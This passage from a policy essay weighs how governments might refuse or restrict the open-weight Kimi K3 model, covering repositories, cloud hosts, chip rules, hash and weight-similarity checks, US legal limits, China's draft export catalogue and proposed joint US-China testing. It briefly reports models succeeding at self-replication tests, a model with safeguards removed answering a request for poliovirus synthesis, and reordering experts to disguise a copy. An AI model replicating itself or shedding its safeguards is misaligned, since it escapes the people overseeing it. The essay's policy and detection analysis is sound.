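| Kimi K3 as released | About 1,490 GB | 3.3 hours | 19 |
| Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits per weight | About 875 GB | 1.9 hours | 11 |
| Qwen3.6 27B at 16 bits | 56 GB | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B at 8 bits | 31 GB | 4 minutes | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 30 GB | 4 minutes | 1 |

At four bits per weight, the distilled model would take up about seven gigabytes and run on a good gaming computer. It is much weaker than R1, so refusing R1 would still deny its users some capability. But small models are improving quickly. In Palisade Research's self-replication tests, Qwen3.6 27B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5 122B, an earlier model more than four times its size. Running a model of a given ability takes less hardware over time, so officials can't count on K3's size to protect them for long.

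### Repositories, cloud companies and app stores

Companies that give people access to models are often the best placed to act, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Khawam similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

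The most obvious place to enforce a refusal is the model repository. If Hugging Face removed K3's page, it would stop casual users and any company whose software downloads the weights from there automatically, but copies would survive elsewhere. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the file kept circulating over BitTorrent, which has no central site to close.

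An order to cloud companies would affect far more legitimate use, since most businesses would rather pay a host than run three servers. A host that advertises K3 is easy to find, but a company that only rents out machines would have to check customers' identities and look for suspicious patterns, such as a 1.5-terabyte upload followed by a rental of 20 accelerators. Many ordinary customers would match that pattern too, and a malicious customer could encrypt the file, use a smaller model or rent from a company in another country.

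Removing a model's app from app stores affects the people least likely to cause a catastrophe. If the Kimi app were removed, new phone users could not install it, but they could open the website in a browser, and existing users would keep the app. When South Korea had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended, people who had already installed it could still use it. A government would also have to get internet providers to block the website, and neither step would affect somebody running the weights at home.

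### Regulated companies, government buyers and chips

Banks, hospitals and power companies would mostly obey a refusal because regulators inspect them and can fine them or withdraw their licences. Government agencies and their contractors would obey for similar reasons. Obeying protects these organisations from hidden flaws in the refused model, but it doesn't stop a terrorist from downloading the model.

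Access to chips affects who can train the next model more than who can run the current one. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips sets a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Holding K3 takes 19 H100s, or 2.5 per cent of the threshold.

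The rule also applies only to data centres serving companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, so it would not affect an American with 19 H100s. Limits tight enough to cover that person would also cover thousands of universities and small companies, but would not cover anyone running a distilled model on a gaming computer.

### The malicious user with a private copy

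None of these measures stops someone who has already saved the weights and owns, or can quietly rent, the hardware to run them. In an example MacCarthy describes, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct, so the example shows that the safeguards were gone but not that the model could help someone make the virus.

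MacCarthy still thinks a ban is worthwhile. He notes that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people evade the bans. He argues that a ban would push dangerous models into the criminal underground, where they would be harder to find. He also claims that bad actors would have to use a platform such as Hugging Face or a large cloud company, both of which an American ban could reach. That claim is too strong, because people can also share models over file-sharing networks and run some of them on a single accelerator.

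His broader argument is better, because a ban doesn't have to stop everybody to reduce the risk. Suppose 20 people would try to misuse a model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

If a ban kept the model from 18 of the 20 would-be attackers, the risk would fall to about 2 per cent. But the people who get around a ban are probably the more capable ones. If the remaining two each had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the risk would still be almost 10 per cent. A ban would work better against impulsive attackers than against an organised group or a foreign intelligence service.

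A government could also make it a crime to possess a refused model. People who had downloaded the model before the refusal would need time to delete it. Police would rarely find a copy unless they were already investigating its owner, so the law would probably be more useful as an extra charge against someone caught planning an attack than as a way to find copies.

Private users still have to do some things that others can detect. A person who wants to make a virus has to order DNA or obtain a sample, and a self-replicating model has to break into other people's computers. DNA suppliers can check every order, and network operators can look for intrusions, without knowing whether an AI model was involved or which one.

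### Renamed and altered copies

A refusal also has to cover the same model under another name. The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so a repository could automatically reject any upload whose hash matches K3's. However, changing a single weight or compressing the model produces a completely different hash.

A model's design is harder to disguise. According to Moonshot AI, K3 has 93 layers, 896 experts and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. A file with exactly those dimensions deserves a closer look, but the match only suggests that it is a copy of K3, since another developer could use the published design and train its own weights.

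Testers with both files can compare the weights directly. They treat each set of weights as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculate the cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

An exact copy scores 1. If two developers trained their models separately and the weights behaved like random numbers centred on zero, the score would be close to 0. With a sample of a million weights, it would rarely differ from 0 by more than 0.003. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy should score close to 1. Even the 2.5-bit version of K3 should clearly resemble the original.

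Someone who wants to hide a copy can reorder its parts. K3 would give the same answers with its experts in a different order, as long as the part of the model that chooses between them was changed to match. A simple comparison of the weights would then line up the wrong numbers and find little similarity. Testers can avoid this by matching up the experts first, or by comparing properties that reordering doesn't affect.

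The results of methods that trace a model's ancestry through its weights can be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared summary statistics of the weights in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built its model on Alibaba's. Huawei's laboratory denied this. Two models with similar designs might produce similar statistics without sharing any weights. A regulator would need a method that experts had tested on many models of known ancestry before using it to refuse a model.

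False matches would also add up. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so checking them all with a false-match rate of one in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 2,000.

Distilled models are the hardest to trace because they need not share any weights with the original. A model can learn another model's typical phrases, or even to give that model's name when asked who made it, from ordinary training data, because the internet is full of chatbot text. These habits therefore don't prove distillation. If Moonshot did distil Anthropic's Fable, Anthropic's records of who sent Fable millions of questions would be better evidence than anything in K3's weights. Models offered only through an API are also hard to trace, because outsiders can see their answers but not their weights.

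A model's ancestry matters less to a government that screens for capability than to one that screens by origin. If officials suspect that an unfamiliar model is K3 with some changes, they can test what it can do. Tracing its ancestry would save them some work, since they could provisionally extend the refusal of K3 to close copies and let the developer of a derivative show that it had removed the dangerous ability. A government that screens by origin can't fall back on capability tests, so a Chinese model that passes as Singaporean would evade its rule.

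### American limits on controlling published weights

An exception for "informational materials" limits the ICTS authority. Congress added it in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

Weights partly fit the exception because they are a finished file that anyone can copy, often for free. But nobody reads 2.8 trillion numbers for what they express, and the file works more like a machine than a film. No court appears to have settled whether the exception covers weights. A contract to build a new model for a customer would be easier to restrict than a finished file.

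Congress could avoid the exception by passing a separate law, as it did in 2024 after the courts blocked the first restrictions on TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because of the data a Chinese-owned company could collect about Americans. The government could make the same argument about the Kimi app, but lawmakers would have to rely on evidence of danger, such as a failed capability test, to restrict weights on an American server.

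The First Amendment would still apply. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the recipient requested it. Americans therefore have some right to receive foreign speech, but it is unclear how far computer files count as speech.

The closest precedents come from encryption. Until 1996 the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and people needed a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 an appeals court agreed with him that source code can be protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the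 rehearing took place. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

That protection has limits. In 2001 a third appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did. An order to take down K3's weights would have a better chance if officials likewise defended it with evidence that the model helps people make weapons, rather than with objections to the views in its answers about Taiwan. Weights may also get less protection than source code because people don't read weights the way programmers read code.

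The encryption controls also suggest what a refusal might achieve. Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. In January 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. People outside the United States could already get PGP, a strong encryption program that had spread online in 1991, and supporters later exported its source code legally as a printed book. For years the controls weakened the products that ordinary customers used, but they did little to stop a determined person from getting strong encryption. A refusal of foreign weights would go further than these controls, because they applied only to exports and never prevented Americans from importing or using foreign encryption.

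### China's Announcement 48

The state where a developer is based, which for K3's successors is China, can act before the weights are public, when there may be only one organisation to deal with. It can demand a copy, question the engineers and delay the release.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that are AI technologies, six would be prohibited and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

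A developer would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

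No Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount, according to ChinaTalk (2026), which cites Epoch AI. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the computing threshold. K3 is well above the parameter threshold, which also covers Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen models. A developer could stay below the parameter threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

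The top-ten condition is vaguer. ChinaTalk points out that the ministries have not chosen an organisation to do the ranking, and that they would count rankings for usage, safety and training efficiency as well as performance. A small model could therefore qualify by ranking in the top ten on any one of these measures.

These conditions select models by size and standing, and don't require tests of what a model can do. Other entries are closer to the hazards that catastrophic-risk screening covers. China would prohibit exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, and require a licence for AI that finds software flaws above a certain level. The biomedical entries include a ban on exporting techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions.

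### Whether the Chinese draft reaches published weights

The draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain, so it does not cover K3's weights. Publishing a new model above the thresholds would be an export, but the commerce ministry plans to give open-source releases automatic licences that take effect almost as soon as a developer files, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Once the model is published, the exemption covers it too.

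Under the licence as drafted, Chinese officials would learn of a release but might not have time to examine it. The planned automatic licences cover only restricted technologies, so a developer could not use them to publish a prohibited one, such as an attack tool that met the malicious-code criteria. But if somebody published such a tool anyway, the exemption as Akin describes it would cover later exports, because it applies to every AI entry.

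Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing foreigners to use it, or passing control of it to a foreign owner. The requirement also covers exports already under way on that date. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example.

It is less clear whether a developer must register before posting free weights. An open licence does permit foreigners to use the technology, and ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to include open-source releases. As of 20 November, Akin considered the scope of the duty unsettled. Registration also differs from an export licence, since its stated purpose is to collect information about exports and guard against potential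 risks.

The comment period ended on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* confirmed that the consultation was over and defended the open-source exceptions. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposals, though the firm may have written it earlier. As ChinaTalk observes, a developer with a very large model has a reason to publish it quickly before the rules are final. The draft could therefore put more powerful weights online in the short term.

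### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government, acting as an exporting state, issued Anthropic a licence order that also covered foreigners inside the United States. Khawam reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, and access to Fable 5 returned 19 days after the order.

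The cutoff was quick and nearly complete because one company held the weights, but it was also indiscriminate. Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that countries without leading AI developers use open-weight models as one form of insurance. For those countries, it is an advantage that nobody can recall the weights.

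The United States and China have drawn the line between use and export in nearly opposite places:

| How the model reaches foreigners | China's draft of October 2026 | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API or app | Outside the controls | Licence required for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, later lifted |
| Unpublished weights installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required above the thresholds | No general control on weights after November |
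| Publication of new weights | Automatic licence planned | No general control |
| Weights already public | Exempt | No general control |

On paper, the United States briefly had a general rule for model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but excluded models with published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing this control. Commerce formally removed the control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

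Controlling API access makes sense if the government is worried about what foreigners can do with a model. China's approach does more to protect the technology itself, since a customer who only sends questions to a server does not learn how the model works. Neither government's controls cover the publication of weights, which matters most for catastrophic risk because they can never reverse it. Just Security doubts that export controls are the right way to fill this gap, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

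### Proposals for shared US-China testing

MacCarthy considers offshore hosts and users a bigger enforcement problem than open weights themselves, and he proposes cooperating with China to address it. He thinks this could work if the cooperation stayed narrow, technical and focused on threats to both countries, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The two governments already cooperate against online scam centres and networks that trade in child sexual abuse material, despite their disputes over trade and chips.

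By mid-October the two governments had made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Xinhua reports that the Chinese commerce ministry, when explaining Announcement 48, offered to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading or escaping control. Notification after an incident is useful, but it would not stop a dangerous model from being published. To prevent that, the governments would need to share test results before release.

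Neither government would hand over its best unreleased models, so each would probably have to test its own developers' work. A limited arrangement for open-weight models could run as follows:

1. Both sides agree on a set of tests. Hacking and self-replication are the easiest places to start because a computer can score them and the questions need not contain nuclear secrets.
2. Before a Chinese developer publishes a model, Chinese testers run the tests with the developer's help. They send the results to the United States with the hash of the file they tested.
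3. After publication, American testers check that the public file has the same hash, download it and repeat the tests.
4. American testers do the same for American open-weight models, and Chinese testers check their results.

The repeat tests would discourage cheating, since either side could catch the other reporting a false score. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when each side measured a test explosion at the other's site to compare methods for checking a treaty limit on the size of nuclear tests.

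The obvious weakness is that the strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers could try them through an API but could not verify a score as thoroughly as the Americans could verify K3's. Beijing might reasonably see that as a bad bargain, and Washington would be reluctant to fix it by sharing weights. Each government might also worry that an agreed set of hacking tests would help the other train better attackers.

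Shared tests would also need consequences. The two governments might agree to delay any model that scored above a set threshold, which would give software companies time to fix the flaws it could find. China's planned licences would offer a legal way to do this, because the commerce ministry could withhold automatic approval from such a model. The draft of Announcement 48 does not connect licences to any such test.
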